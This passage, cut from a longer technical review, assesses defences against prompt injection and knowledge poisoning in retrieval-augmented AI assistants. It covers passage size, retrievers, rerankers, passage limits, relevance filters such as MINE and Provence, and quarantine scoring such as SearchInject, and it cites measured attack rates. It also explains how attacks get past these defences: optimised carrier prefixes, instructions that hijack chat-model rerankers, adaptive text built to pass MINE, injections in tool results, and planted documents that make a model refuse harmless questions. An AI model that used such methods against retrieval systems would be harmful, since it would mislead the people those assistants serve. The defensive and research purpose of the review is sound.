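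An attacker who expects the text to be split can avoid most of that loss. Nie and colleagues built an attack in which every fragment of the text makes sense and matches the question. Its median ratio was 0.81 at 128 characters and 0.95 at 512. The attack succeeded in about 70% to 86% of cases at 128 characters and 87% to 94% at 512. Success rates were lowest with late chunking, which computes embeddings over the whole document before splitting it, so that the surrounding text affects each passage's embedding.

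Short passages have two further drawbacks. Splitting a long document creates many index entries, which the researchers who found EchoLeak used to match one email to many questions. An injected instruction also makes up a larger share of a short passage, which may give it more influence over a model that compares passages. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the highest attack success on DBPedia, whose documents average 50 words. But this is only a correlation across a few datasets, and SciFact, whose documents average 214 words, was harder to attack than a dataset whose documents average 292.

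### Retrieving a short passage and adding its surroundings

A sentence such as "Submit the form within 30 days" matches a question about deadlines well, but a reader can't tell which country or which kind of claim it covers. Some systems therefore search over short passages, then give the model the matching passage and the text around it. Developers call this sentence-window retrieval when the system adds neighbouring sentences, and parent-document retrieval when it adds the larger section or the whole document.

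Expanding the matched passages restores the exposure that short passages had removed. If the staff assistant finds three matches of 50 tokens and expands each to 200, the model receives 600 tokens instead of 150. A planted comment 60 tokens after the needed sentence is then back in the context if the expansion extends that far.

The retriever also scores only the short match, not the text added around it, so a comment that doesn't resemble the question can enter the context if it is next to a sentence that closely does. Anyone allowed to comment on a useful page can therefore get text into the context without an optimised prefix.

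An operator who needs the text around a match can limit how much is added. The document's title and section heading often supply the missing context in a dozen tokens. If that isn't enough, the system can stop expanding where the author changes, or score the added sentences against the question before including them. An auditor should look for the marker in the expanded text, because a carrier added with the surrounding text would not appear in a log of the short matches.

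### Keyword, embedding and hybrid retrieval

In tests by Pereira and colleagues, the choice of retriever had a larger effect than passage size. Compared with BM25, embedding search reduced exposure by 4 percentage points and attack success by 7.3, and raised the share of correct answers by 9.8. A graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents, reduced exposure by 17 points and attack success by 14.3. It also made the answering model decline to answer 7.8 points more often.

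These figures don't show that embedding search is safer in general, because the planted passages repeated the question's words, which is the surest way to score well on BM25. An attacker who optimises text for the embedding model can reverse the advantage, as Chang and colleagues' prefixes did. The benefit also depended on the dataset. On HotpotQA, exposure was high with all three retrievers and came close to 100% at the larger values of k.

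An operator also cannot assume that the embedding model with the lowest exposure will have the fewest successful attacks. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another study of knowledge poisoning, compared four embedding models and found that attack success did not rise steadily with the share of queries for which a planted document ranked first. Each result came from a single run, and the ranking measure counted any planted document, even one written for another question.

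Hybrid retrieval usually improves recall because keyword and embedding search can each find passages that the other misses. Its effect on prompt-injection exposure depends on how the system merges the two lists of results. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) for every list it appears in.

Suppose a carrier has a prefix optimised for the embedding model and ranks first in the embedding list, but is missing from the keyword list because it shares no words with the question. It scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A benign passage that ranks 61st in both lists scores slightly more, at 2/121. If at least k benign passages are in the top 61 of both lists, the carrier can't enter the top k.

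A carrier that contains the question's own words as well as an optimised prefix could rank highly in both lists, so merging them would not lower its rank. A system that takes the top five passages from each list separately is even more exposed, because a carrier needs to reach the top five in only one list. These conclusions follow from the formula, not from an attack test. Pereira and colleagues leave hybrid retrieval and reranking to future work, so their results don't show how a combined system would perform.

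### Rerankers as a target

A good reranker moves relevant passages up, so the operator can admit fewer passages without losing recall. In one test by Yin and colleagues, reranking BM25's top hundred passages with Qwen3-14B raised nDCG@10 from 0.51 to 0.75. This score measures only relevance, and whether reranking also reduces exposure to prompt injection depends on how the attacker wrote the carrier.

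Malicious text written without a reranker in mind often fails when the system uses one. The three older attacks that Nie and colleagues tested succeeded in 84% to 96% of cases against a system with only a retriever and an answering model, but in 12% to 37% after passage splitting and a reranker were added. Accuracy without an attack averaged about 49% in both systems. Because splitting and reranking were added together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop in attack success.

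Nie and colleagues designed an attack for the longer pipeline that succeeded in 89% to 96% of cases. A version optimised for the retriever alone succeeded in only 14% with GPT-4o. An attacker can develop the full attack on similar open models, without access to the operator's own reranker. The paper's text and tables disagree in places, for example on which part of the attack matters most, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

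A reranker built on a chat model can also follow injected instructions. It receives the question and several candidate passages in one prompt, and an instruction in any passage can replace the ranking task or redefine what counts as relevant. Yin and colleagues tested both attacks by inserting an injection into every irrelevant passage among BM25's top hundred, leaving the relevant ones unchanged.

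| Reranker | nDCG@10, no injection | Lowest under attack | Highest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25 order) | 0.51 | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Under attack, the three chat models ranked the candidates much worse than BM25 alone had. This is a worst case, because an attacker would rarely control every irrelevant candidate. But even when only one of four passages contained an injection, placed at its end, Llama-3.3-70B chose that passage in over 99% of trials. Larger models were generally easier to steer than smaller ones.

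Prompt injection barely affected the Flan-T5 models. They are older and use a different design, in which one part of the network encodes the whole input before another part writes the output. Choosing Flan-T5-XL over Qwen3-14B would lower nDCG@10 by about 0.05 on clean passages. It would also restrict the prompt format, because Flan-T5 failed to produce valid output when asked to order a whole list, even without an attack.

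A reranker that resists injected instructions can still give a high rank to text that only seems relevant. Bigdeli and colleagues tested sentences that raise a passage's rank, and these worked on several types of reranker, so changing the type isn't enough protection by itself. Scoring each passage separately would stop one passage from affecting how the model reads the others, but a passage could still inflate its own score.

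Adding a reranker raised attack success in later product-page tests by Yin and colleagues, so an operator should measure prompt-injection exposure with and without one.

### How many passages to admit

Suppose that each passage the system admits has a 0.5% chance of being a carrier, and that the chances are independent. The chance of admitting at least one carrier among k passages is then

exposure@k = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ᵏ

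Exposure is 4.9% with ten passages and 1.5% with three. At such low rates, exposure is nearly proportional to the number of passages, so cutting that number by 70% cuts exposure by almost 70%.

That holds for carriers that arrive mostly by chance, such as an old web page with a prank in its metadata. If an attacker has placed the carrier at rank 1, cutting from ten passages to three does not remove it. The next table shows both cases for the expenses question, where the relevant passages are at ranks 1 and 4, a third relevant passage is missing from the results, and each passage has 200 tokens. In the last column, the carrier is the tampered expenses policy itself, at rank 1.

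| Passages admitted | Recall | Unneeded tokens | Exposure, random carriers (%) | Exposure, carrier at rank 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 1,940 | 4.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 740 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 570 | 1.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 170 | 0.5 | 100 |

For this question, going from ten passages to four loses no recall and removes more than half of the random exposure. Going from four to three reduces exposure by only another half a percentage point and loses the relevant passage at rank 4, which may be the one with the deadline. The best cut-off differs between questions, so an operator should plot recall@k and exposure@k over the whole test set and look for the point where recall levels off.

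Passages may also not be independent even when no attacker controls their rank. If all ten come from one document, and either every passage in it contains an injection or none does, exposure is 0.5% rather than the 4.9% for independent passages. But when the document does contain the injection, the instruction appears in the prompt ten times. Limiting each document to one or two passages reduces this repetition and leaves room for other sources.

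Measured exposure rises with k. Pereira and colleagues found that exposure was 4.2 percentage points higher with three passages than with two, and 9.2 points higher with five. Attack success rose less, by at most 4.4 points with five passages, perhaps because the extra legitimate passages sometimes corrected the false one.

This dilution is the main security argument for a larger k. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) planted five false passages per question and had GPT-4o answer with either five or fifteen passages in its context. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on three question sets. The attacker had no access to the retriever in the attacks shown.

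| Passages given to GPT-4o | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 94 | 70 |
| Five, no attack | 82 | 97 | 92 |
| Five, under attack | 65 | 56 | 28 |
| Fifteen, under attack | 74 | 89 | 34 |

Accuracy improved with fifteen passages but stayed below the clean system's. With 100 questions in each set, only the TriviaQA gain is clearly too large to be due to chance. *PIDP-Attack* (2026), which combines planted passages with a tampered user query, also lists dilution among the reasons its attack fails, along with planted passages failing to reach the top k.

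Adding more accurate passages is a poor defence against injected instructions. Several accurate passages can counter a false deadline because they answer the same question differently, but they don't contradict an instruction to call a tool. Chang and colleagues' tests showed that a single carrier can be enough for a hijack.

Reducing k, the number of passages given to the model, is equally weak against an instruction that the reranker places near the top. When Yin and colleagues gave the model five product pages instead of ten, the fixed override's success rate fell by only half a percentage point, because the reranker had already moved the page containing it into the top five.

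### Irrelevant passages and accuracy

Yu and colleagues (2024) found that answering models stop benefiting from more context at around five pages, and Yin and colleagues admitted five pages in line with that finding. The finding concerns accuracy, not security, but it suggests that a team that keeps k high to improve answers could lower it to reduce exposure without making them worse.

Pereira and colleagues' results also suggest a modest effect. Going from two passages to five lowered the rate at which models declined to answer by 5.4 percentage points and changed the share of correct answers by at most 6 points in either direction. But every database setup in their study contained planted passages, so these results don't isolate how harmless extra passages affect accuracy.

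The BrowseComp-Plus results also don't show how much harm irrelevant documents did, because GPT-4.1 missed much of the evidence when it had to search. That could partly explain why it did far better when given only the evidence.

An operator can measure how irrelevant passages affect accuracy by running a test on the assistant's own questions. The test gives the model all the relevant passages each time, adds zero, three or eight irrelevant ones that the retriever returned, and varies their order. The operator can reduce k as far as recall allows even if accuracy stays the same, because the extra passages then add exposure and cost with no benefit. If accuracy falls as irrelevant passages are added, the case for a smaller k is stronger.

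### A minimum score, and returning nothing

A fixed k admits the same number of passages whether the matches are good or bad, while a minimum score lets the number vary. Suppose the reranker scores the first four passages for the expenses question between 0.63 and 0.94, and the fifth at 0.41. With a minimum of 0.6 and k still ten as an upper limit, the system admits four passages, and recall stays at 0.67. It would admit only one passage for a question with one good match.

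An operator can look up the scores of all the relevant passages in the test set and set the minimum score low enough to keep, say, 95% of them. The operator has to reset it whenever the retriever or reranker changes, because scores from different models aren't comparable. Raw BM25 scores are a poor basis for a minimum, since they tend to grow with the number of words in the question. Scores from reciprocal rank fusion are worse, because the passage that ranks first in both lists gets 2/61 even if it has nothing to do with the question.

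A minimum score removes weak matches like the newsletter, but it can't remove a carrier that outscores an honest passage without removing that passage too. Raising the minimum enough to exclude optimised carriers would exclude the honest passages first.

If no passage reaches the minimum score, the system can return nothing. This matters most for questions that the collection can't answer. If a fifth of employees' questions have no answer in the company's files and the assistant always admits ten passages, at least a fifth of the passages it admits are useless, however good the ranking is. Legitimate passages also score lowest on these questions, so a passage carrying an injected instruction can rank first with a lower score.

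Li and colleagues reported that GPT-4o answered 94% of TriviaQA questions correctly with no passages and 56% with the attacker's passages in the context. Those passages were deliberately misleading, so ordinary irrelevant ones would probably reduce accuracy less.

The software has to make this decision before the model reads anything. Declining to answer after reading ten passages may make the model's response safer, but the model has already read whatever they contained. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b declined 8 percentage points less often than Llama 4 Scout, and its attack success rate was 16.9 points higher. Both models had the same exposure, because the choice of answering model doesn't affect retrieval.

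When the search returns nothing, the staff assistant can say that it found no policy on the subject and name someone to ask. If it answers from its training data instead, it avoids the carrier but may invent a deadline. An operator should track how often the search returns nothing for questions the files do answer, and how often it returns passages for questions they don't. Raising the minimum score increases the first rate and reduces the second. An attacker can still get through by writing a document that seems to answer a question no other file covers, since that document would score well.

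## Keeping only the text that answers the question

In the expenses example, the two relevant passages contain 400 tokens, but only 60 are needed to answer the question. If someone has added a comment to the expenses policy, reducing k can't remove the comment without also removing the policy.

An operator can instead filter the text inside each passage, after reranking and before the answering model reads it. An extractive filter copies some sentences and drops the rest, while an abstractive filter uses a language model to write a shorter text. Developers built both mainly to save computing time and improve accuracy. An abstractive filter adds a security risk because its model reads any injected instruction and could write anything in response, whereas an extractive filter can pass on only text that is already in the passage.

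### Selecting sentences

The simplest extractive filter splits each passage into sentences, computes an embedding for each one, and keeps those closest to the question, just as the retriever does with passages. *RECOMP* (2023) introduced a trained version of this filter, along with a summariser. Its extractor embeds the question and each sentence separately, and the operator decides how many sentences to keep.

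Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) criticise both embedding each sentence separately and keeping a fixed number of sentences per passage in *Provence*. A sentence such as "This must happen within 30 days" means little on its own, so its embedding may be far from that of a question about claims. A fixed number is wrong for most passages. If the operator asks for two sentences per passage, the filter takes two from the hotel's brochure, although the answer needs none. Chirkova and colleagues tried a minimum score instead, but it often lowered accuracy because similarity scores have different ranges for different questions.

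Provence is a small filtering model that reads the question and the whole passage together. It gives each token a probability of being worth keeping, then keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold. It can therefore keep any number of a passage's sentences, from none to all. Provence can also rerank passages in the same pass, so pruning adds almost no time. It ranked passages about as well as the reranker it started from.

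To train their filter, Chirkova and colleagues retrieved five passages for each of 370,000 search queries. They had Llama-3-8B answer each question from one passage at a time and cite the sentences it used, then used those sentences as the labels. When they instead labelled everything related to the question, the filter did worse. The narrower labels should also help defend against prompt injection, because a brochure can be related to the question without answering it.

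On seven question sets, including medical research, course syllabuses and news, Provence removed about 50% to 80% of the text with little or no loss of accuracy. Chirkova and colleagues did not test it against injected instructions, and two of its settings could help an attacker. In their tests, the filter always kept the first sentence, which held the page's title, to give the answering model the passage's topic. Anyone who can edit a title could therefore insert text that the filter would not remove. The filter also keeps or drops whole sentences, so it keeps a short instruction placed inside a sentence that answers the question.

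Other pruning tools delete individual words. LLMLingua, for example, removes words that a language model can easily predict, regardless of the question. Chirkova and colleagues point out that such tools shorten the text without removing any of its content. Such a tool could halve the context and leave an injected instruction readable, so operators shouldn't treat a compression rate as a measure of reduced exposure.

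### Having a language model pick the lines

A general-purpose language model can also do the selecting. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to shorten web pages for agents, which often have to read tens of thousands of tokens per page. It numbers the lines of the page and gives them to a small model along with the user's task. The model returns the ranges of line numbers to keep, and the software deletes the rest.

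The small model reads the whole page, so an injected instruction could influence it. But the software uses only the line numbers in the model's output. At worst, the model selects the attacker's lines or leaves out lines that the agent needs. It can't add a sentence or change a deadline. FocusAgent's model also writes out its reasoning before giving the line numbers, so this protection works only if the software discards that reasoning.

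Kerboua and colleagues tested agents on 330 office tasks. An agent without this filter completed 53.6% of them. FocusAgent completed between 43.9% and 53.2%, depending on which model selected the lines. Agents with BM25 or embedding filters, which worked on 200-token pieces and removed a little over half of the text, completed 42.4% to 45.8%. Kerboua and colleagues suspect that these filters dropped parts of the page that the agent needs but the task description doesn't mention.

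A variant of FocusAgent reportedly made injections in banners and pop-ups much less successful, without reducing task completion when there was no attack. The standard version prompts the selecting model to keep lines when in doubt, which helps the agent finish its task but would also let more doubtful text through.

### Rewriting and summarising

RECOMP's summariser is a small model trained on summaries written by GPT-3.5. It writes a short summary that addresses the question, or nothing if the passage has nothing relevant. The survey *Contextual Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this kind of compressor can combine information from several documents, which an extractor can't. Researchers still use RECOMP's summariser for comparison, as in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), but it is slow because it generates its summary one token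 at a time. In a speed test by Chirkova and colleagues with 50 questions, it took 499 seconds, compared with 25 for Provence and 12 for RECOMP's sentence extractor.

A summariser can also invent facts. If it follows an injected instruction, the summary may include a false deadline or a new instruction. The answering model would then read that text as part of the system's own summary, with no sign that it came from a comment on a shared page.

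Summaries also make exposure harder to measure. An auditor who searches the final context for a marker will miss an instruction that the summariser has paraphrased and record the carrier as removed.

A small model trained only to summarise may be harder to hijack than a chat model. Yin and colleagues found that injections barely affected the older Flan-T5 rerankers, which have a similar design to RECOMP's summariser. But they tested ranking, so their result is weak evidence about summarising.

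An operator who needs summaries can give the summariser no tools and run an extractive filter first, so that the summariser reads less outside text. Having a separate model read untrusted text is a larger change that belongs with the design of agents. If the operator needs only shorter text, the software can check that every sentence the model returns appears word for word in the source and reject any sentence that does not. This restores the main advantage of extraction, which is that it returns only source text.

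### How MINE selects spans

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, designed an extractive filter specifically to stop injected instructions. It keeps the spans most relevant to the question, on the assumption that an attacker's instruction is usually about something else. It doesn't look for commands or suspicious wording, needs no training, and makes no extra calls to a language model.

1. MINE joins the retrieved passages and splits them at sentence boundaries. It merges short sentences until each span has at least 50 characters.
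2. An embedding model computes embeddings of the question and every span, scaled to length 1.
3. MINE searches for a set of spans that is close to the question as a group and whose members are close to one another.
4. It keeps the k spans with the highest weights from this search and puts the most relevant first. Phan and colleagues set k to 5 for short contexts and 40 for long ones.
5. It adds a prompt telling the answering model to use only this evidence.

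The third step gives each set S a score:

score(S) = MI(S) − α × Var(S)

MI(S) = −½ ln(1 − s²)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the set's average embedding, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is exact for two normally distributed quantities with correlation s, and Phan and colleagues use it as an approximation. It depends only on s, so it adds no information beyond the similarity, but it gives high similarities more weight. A similarity of 0.8 gives −½ ln(0.36), or 0.51, and a similarity of 0.3 gives −½ ln(0.91), or 0.05.

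Var(S) measures scatter as the average squared distance between each span's embedding and the set's average embedding, with that average rescaled to length 1. The constant α, set to 0.4, determines how much scatter counts against a set.

Suppose two sentences from the expenses policy each have a similarity of 0.8 to the employee's question and 0.9 to each other. An injected instruction on an unrelated subject has a similarity of 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to each policy sentence. An injected instruction about expense claims has a similarity of 0.75 to the question and 0.85 to each policy sentence.

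| Spans in the set | MI | Scatter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated instruction alone | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| One policy sentence | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Both policy sentences | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Both, plus the unrelated instruction | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both, plus the instruction about claims | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Adding the unrelated instruction to the two policy sentences lowers MI only from 0.56 to 0.52, because the policy sentences dominate the average. The scatter penalty causes most of the drop in the score. The instruction about claims barely changes the score.

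Ten spans allow 1,024 possible sets, counting the empty one, and each extra span doubles the number, so MINE doesn't try them all. It starts by giving every span an equal weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weights to calculate the average and the scatter. Over 20 small steps, it shifts weight in whatever direction raises the score most. After each step, it adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they still add up to 1.

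MINE's fourth step keeps k spans whenever there are that many, so MINE always returns something. If k is 5 and only two spans are useful, three others also enter the context.

### How well MINE works

Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions about short encyclopedia passages, each with an injected instruction to do something else. They used five fixed styles of attack, ranging from a plain instruction to conversational text that gradually changes the subject. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of questions for which the model produced the output the attacker wanted, and accuracy is the share it answered correctly.

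Each passage also has a long version, for which GPT-5.4-mini expanded the text before and after the sentence containing the answer, to an average of 4,032 words in total. A separate adaptive attack, described below, was designed to pass MINE. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR), both in percent, for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Defence | Fixed attacks, short | Fixed attacks, long | Adaptive attack, short | Adaptive attack, long |
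|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 / 70.5 | 29.9 / 75.5 | 13.7 / 90.2 | 2.9 / 98.9 |
| Question repeated after the text | 68.2 / 29.4 | 69.9 / 25.5 | 80.0 / 16.3 | 58.5 / 39.8 |
| Five spans most similar to the question | 84.3 / 7.6 | | | |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 69.0 / 0 | 72.1 / 0 | 6.2 / 0 | 23.2 / 0 |
| MINE | 91.9 / 0.55 | 89.3 / 0.43 | 85.5 / 4.8 | 65.1 / 23.2 |

With no attack, accuracy on the short passages was 92.5% without MINE and 92.2% with it, so the filter removed few of the sentences needed to answer the questions.

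Keeping the five most similar spans prevented almost nine in ten of the attacks that otherwise succeeded on short passages. An operator could get much of the benefit from this step alone, without optimising any weights. MINE then reduced the attack success rate from 7.6% to 0.55% (19 of 3,470 attempts) and raised accuracy by almost eight percentage points.

Another test isolated the effect of the scatter penalty. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the ASR was 87.2% with no defence, 12.0% with MINE's relevance term alone, and 0.46% with the penalty added. Phan and colleagues chose α using these same questions, which could make the result look better than it is. But they kept the same value for the long passages and for questions from TriviaQA, where the average ASR was at most 1.6% for all three models they tested.

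MINE was prompted to use only the evidence, but the undefended system wasn't. Phan and colleagues don't report MINE's results without this prompt, so part of its improvement over the undefended system may come from the prompt's wording. The scatter penalty's effect is better established, because only α changed in that test.

### Filtering by relevance and detecting attacks

INDIRECT-PIA takes the opposite approach, learning from labelled attacks to detect and remove injected instructions. With Llama-3.1-70B it stopped every attack in the table, but it lowered accuracy by an amount that depended heavily on the style of attack. On short passages, accuracy averaged 85% for four of the fixed styles and was only 4% for the conversational one. MINE kept 92% accuracy on the conversational attack, with an attack success rate of 0.14%.

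Phan and colleagues explain that INDIRECT-PIA reached its low ASR on the adaptive attack by discarding the text needed for the answer. They call MINE the only usable defence against that attack, which is reasonable for a system that only answers questions. But if an agent can submit claims or send money, its operator might prefer losing the answer to accepting a 23% chance of a hijack.

The difference in accuracy also shows why MINE can remove an instruction written in an unfamiliar way. A model trained to spot commands may miss an instruction introduced by a gradual change of subject, but the text still ends up on a different subject.

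### An attacker who knows the filter

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew MINE's method and all its settings. Phan and colleagues surrounded each instruction with text on the document's subject and made sure the splitter would keep the instruction and that text in one span. They placed two such spans in each document to give the attack two chances.

MINE's ASR rose from 0.55% to 4.8% on short passages and from 0.43% to 23.2% on long ones. One likely reason for the larger rise is that MINE keeps more spans from long passages, so an attacker's span only has to rank in the top 40 rather than the top five. An operator could lower k for long documents, but Phan and colleagues don't report how this would affect accuracy or the adaptive attack.

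Carriers with an optimised prefix, like those of Chang and colleagues, could also get past MINE because, like the retriever, it selects text by embedding similarity. If the prefix and the instruction are in the same span, the words that got the carrier retrieved may also get it through the filter. Using a different embedding model for filtering should make this harder, but such prefixes sometimes transfer between models. Phan and colleagues did not test such carriers, and they put the injected text straight into the context, so their results don't show how often a carrier would pass both the retriever and MINE.

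### Injected instructions in tool results

Phan and colleagues also used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the result of one tool call contains an instruction to call another, harmful tool. They tested 510 cases in each of the five styles. They calculated ASR only from runs in which the agent produced a valid tool call or other action in the expected format.

| Defence | Qwen3-30B, ASR (%) | Llama-3.1-70B, ASR (%) | Llama-3.1-70B, valid runs (%) |
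|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| MINE | 0.12 | 2.06 | 90.2 |
| RAGDefender | 0.04 | 0.99 | 88.2 |

RAGDefender groups pieces of text by their similarity to one another and ignores the question. It did slightly better than MINE here, but on the encyclopedia passages it left the ASR at 52% for short contexts and 81% for long ones. Phan and colleagues explain that a tool result contains only a few fields, so an injected one is easy to separate from the rest. Long documents have many sentences that differ for harmless reasons, and a filter needs the question to tell which ones matter.

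To use MINE in this test, Phan and colleagues had to make it split structured data at commas between fields, replace the fixed k with a rule based on the weights, and keep the text in its original order. Operators will therefore probably need to adjust it for each type of data.

The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the agent completed the user's task. A filter that deleted the whole tool result would prevent every attack, and the agent might still produce actions in the right format. An operator would have to check task completion before using MINE in an agent.

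### What these tests leave open

Phan and colleagues tested three open answering models from 2024 and 2025, which obeyed most injected instructions when undefended. Current frontier models obey far fewer, so MINE would prevent fewer hijacks on them. MINE's effect on exposure shouldn't depend on the answering model, but Phan and colleagues report only the final answers, not how often an injected span survived the filter.

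The questions were also easy to filter for because each had a short answer, and in the long version a model had verified that one sentence was enough to answer it. An employee may instead ask about both the deadline for claims and the exchange rate for foreign receipts. The sentence about exchange rates would be further from the others, so the scatter penalty would count against it. Provence has a different weakness with such questions, because it processes one passage at a time without taking into account what the others already cover.

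MINE's splitter is designed for ordinary prose. Phan and colleagues warn that code, tables and languages with different punctuation can produce spans too large to separate an injected instruction from the text around it. Expenses policies often put their limits and rates in a table, so the staff assistant would need a splitter that treats each row as a span and keeps the column headings.

### When the attacker's text is relevant

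All relevance filters depend on the attacker's text being about a different subject from the question. A good filter will usually drop an instruction to write an advertisement, because it has nothing to do with travel expenses. But the employee asked how to do something, so the correct answer is itself a set of instructions, and a planted sentence that adds a false step to the claims procedure would look just like the sentences around it.

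False answers pass the filter even more easily. A sentence with the wrong deadline is as relevant as one with the right deadline, and the filter has no information about which is true. Phan and colleagues note that poisoned passages match the question's topic by design, and they treat knowledge poisoning as a separate problem from the one MINE addresses.

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRAG*, built a benchmark around this weakness from 100 questions about Chinese news. They argue that filters already stop many older attacks, because text that merely shares a subject with the question, or just says that no answer is available, doesn't help answer it. Their own attacks are harder to filter. In the expenses example, they would correspond to:

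- a passage that gives part of the answer and leaves out the rest
- a copy of the policy with a changed deadline
- an advertisement worked into an otherwise accurate sentence
- a false safety warning that names the question and says the other passages are unreliable

Liang and colleagues tested 14 components of RAG systems and found that even the most obvious of these attacks could get past existing retrievers, filters and answering models.

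Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* that a relevance filter helps little against a document written to be relevant. Their attack makes a RAG system refuse to answer a harmless question by planting a document that describes an invented legal, social or physical risk connected with the question. The answering model's safety training then leads it to decline, even though the document contains no instruction to refuse.

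GPT-5.2 scored the relevance of each retrieved passage on the RAGAS scale, and the filter removed passages that scored below 0.5. GPT-5.2 also wrote the answers. ASR here is the share of questions that the system refused or could not answer under attack, out of the questions it answered without an attack.

| Collection | ASR, no filter (%) | ASR, relevance filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76.3 | 71.3 |
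| MS MARCO | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| HotpotQA | 94.5 | 78.5 |

The filter helped somewhat on HotpotQA and hardly at all on MS MARCO, where a difference of 1.8 points on at most 200 questions could be due to chance. Li and colleagues explain that the attack optimises its document for relevance to the question, so a relevance score can't reliably distinguish that document from legitimate evidence.

This filter accepted or rejected whole passages. A filter that judged each sentence might remove parts of the planted document, but many of its sentences would probably survive because the document stays on the question's subject. Filtering could also make the attack stronger by removing legitimate passages that would have helped the model answer. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why a classifier for injected text slightly raised the ASR on two of the three collections.

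### Testing a filter before relying on it

An auditor can extend the earlier end-to-end test by also recording whether the carrier's instruction is still in the context after filtering. Suppose 60 of 200 carriers reach the top ten passages, as before, and the instruction survives filtering in 9 of those 60. Exposure falls from 30% to 4.5%. If the model still follows one in ten of the instructions in its context, the ASR falls from 3% to 0.45%. The model may follow a larger share, however, because the surviving instructions are closer to the question's subject and make up more of a shorter context.

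The same test, run without carriers, should record how many of the needed sentences the filter keeps. A filter that keeps each needed sentence 95% of the time looks accurate, but if an answer needs three of them and the losses are independent, the filter keeps all three in only 86% of cases. If filtering leaves no text, the software shouldn't fall back to the full passages, because that would restore everything the filter removed.

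The carriers in the test should include off-topic instructions, instructions about the question's subject and false answers, with separate results for each.

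## Withholding suspicious passages and weighing their sources

A relevance filter lets through planted instructions that match the question's subject. An operator can add a second check that estimates how likely a passage is to be part of an attack, regardless of its relevance. If this risk score is too high, the software quarantines the passage, withholding it from the model's context but keeping the document in the collection for someone to review.

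The score can draw on the passage's wording, on how closely it resembles the other results, or on where it came from.

### Screening at indexing and at query time

The software can screen each document when it enters the index, or screen the retriever's results for every question. Screening at indexing adds no delay to answers, so the operator can use a slow classifier and have a person review doubtful cases. But the software has to repeat the check whenever someone edits the document or the operator changes the classifier. An assistant that reads live web pages can't screen at indexing because it has no index of its own.

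At query time, the software can also check a passage against the question and the competing passages. "Forward this form to your manager" is normal in a passage about expense claims but odd in one about hotel rooms. The drawback is that the software has to score many candidates before it can answer.

An operator can withhold suspicious passages and weigh their sources, but neither measure removes harmful text that contains no instruction. In Li and colleagues' tests of induced refusals, screening new uploads before indexing stopped most documents with explicit instructions but few of those that caused refusals without one.

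### How SearchInject scores a page

*SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a quarantine system that works at query time, in five steps.

1. The retriever returns its 100 best pages for the query.
2. SearchInject computes three signals for each page. Relevance (r) is the retriever's own score, rescaled. Search abuse (a) reflects signs that someone wrote the page to rank highly, such as a title full of the query's words, heavy repetition, text that overlaps with another source, and suspicious markup. Instruction likelihood (i) comes from short sequences of words and characters that are typical of instructions.
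3. A logistic regression combines the signals into a risk score.
4. SearchInject goes down the ranking and skips every page whose score is above a threshold.
5. It stops when it has accepted ten pages or reached the end of the list.

The risk score is

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the regression learns b and the β weights from labelled pages. The last two terms are interactions, which let the weight of a signal depend on the page's relevance. If a page has an instruction signal of 0.8, for example, the product ir is 0.72 when its relevance is 0.9 and only 0.16 when its relevance is 0.2. The same wording can therefore count for more on a page that ranks highly. Zhou and colleagues don't publish the learned weights, so it is unclear how much the interactions affected the scores.

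They used a separate set of calibration queries to choose the threshold that caught the most planted pages while withholding at most 0.5% of clean pages. This threshold, 0.973853, caught 80.4% of the planted pages and withheld 0.498% of the clean ones. It doesn't mean that a page scoring above it has a 97% chance of being an attack, because the training gave planted and clean pages equal total weight, although planted pages are rare in practice.

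An operator who copies this method needs a large calibration set. If a threshold withholds five of 1,000 clean results, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 1.2%, even if the results are independent. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many clean results they used.

SearchInject replaces withheld pages with lower-ranked ones, so the model still reads ten pages. In the expenses example, withholding the hotel's brochure would bring in the eleventh passage, which is probably no more useful and could also carry an injection. An operator who also sets a minimum relevance score can leave the brochure's place empty.

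### Results on four types of page

Zhou and colleagues tested SearchInject on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. They used 655 queries to train the model, 154 to set the threshold and 300 for the test. For each test query, they made four planted pages:

- Title stuffing repeats the query's main words in the title and first sentence.
- A doorway page opens with a summary written for the query, then gives the instruction.
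- A near duplicate copies most of a relevant abstract and adds the instruction.
- Hidden metadata puts the query's words in fields that the search system indexes but readers hardly notice.

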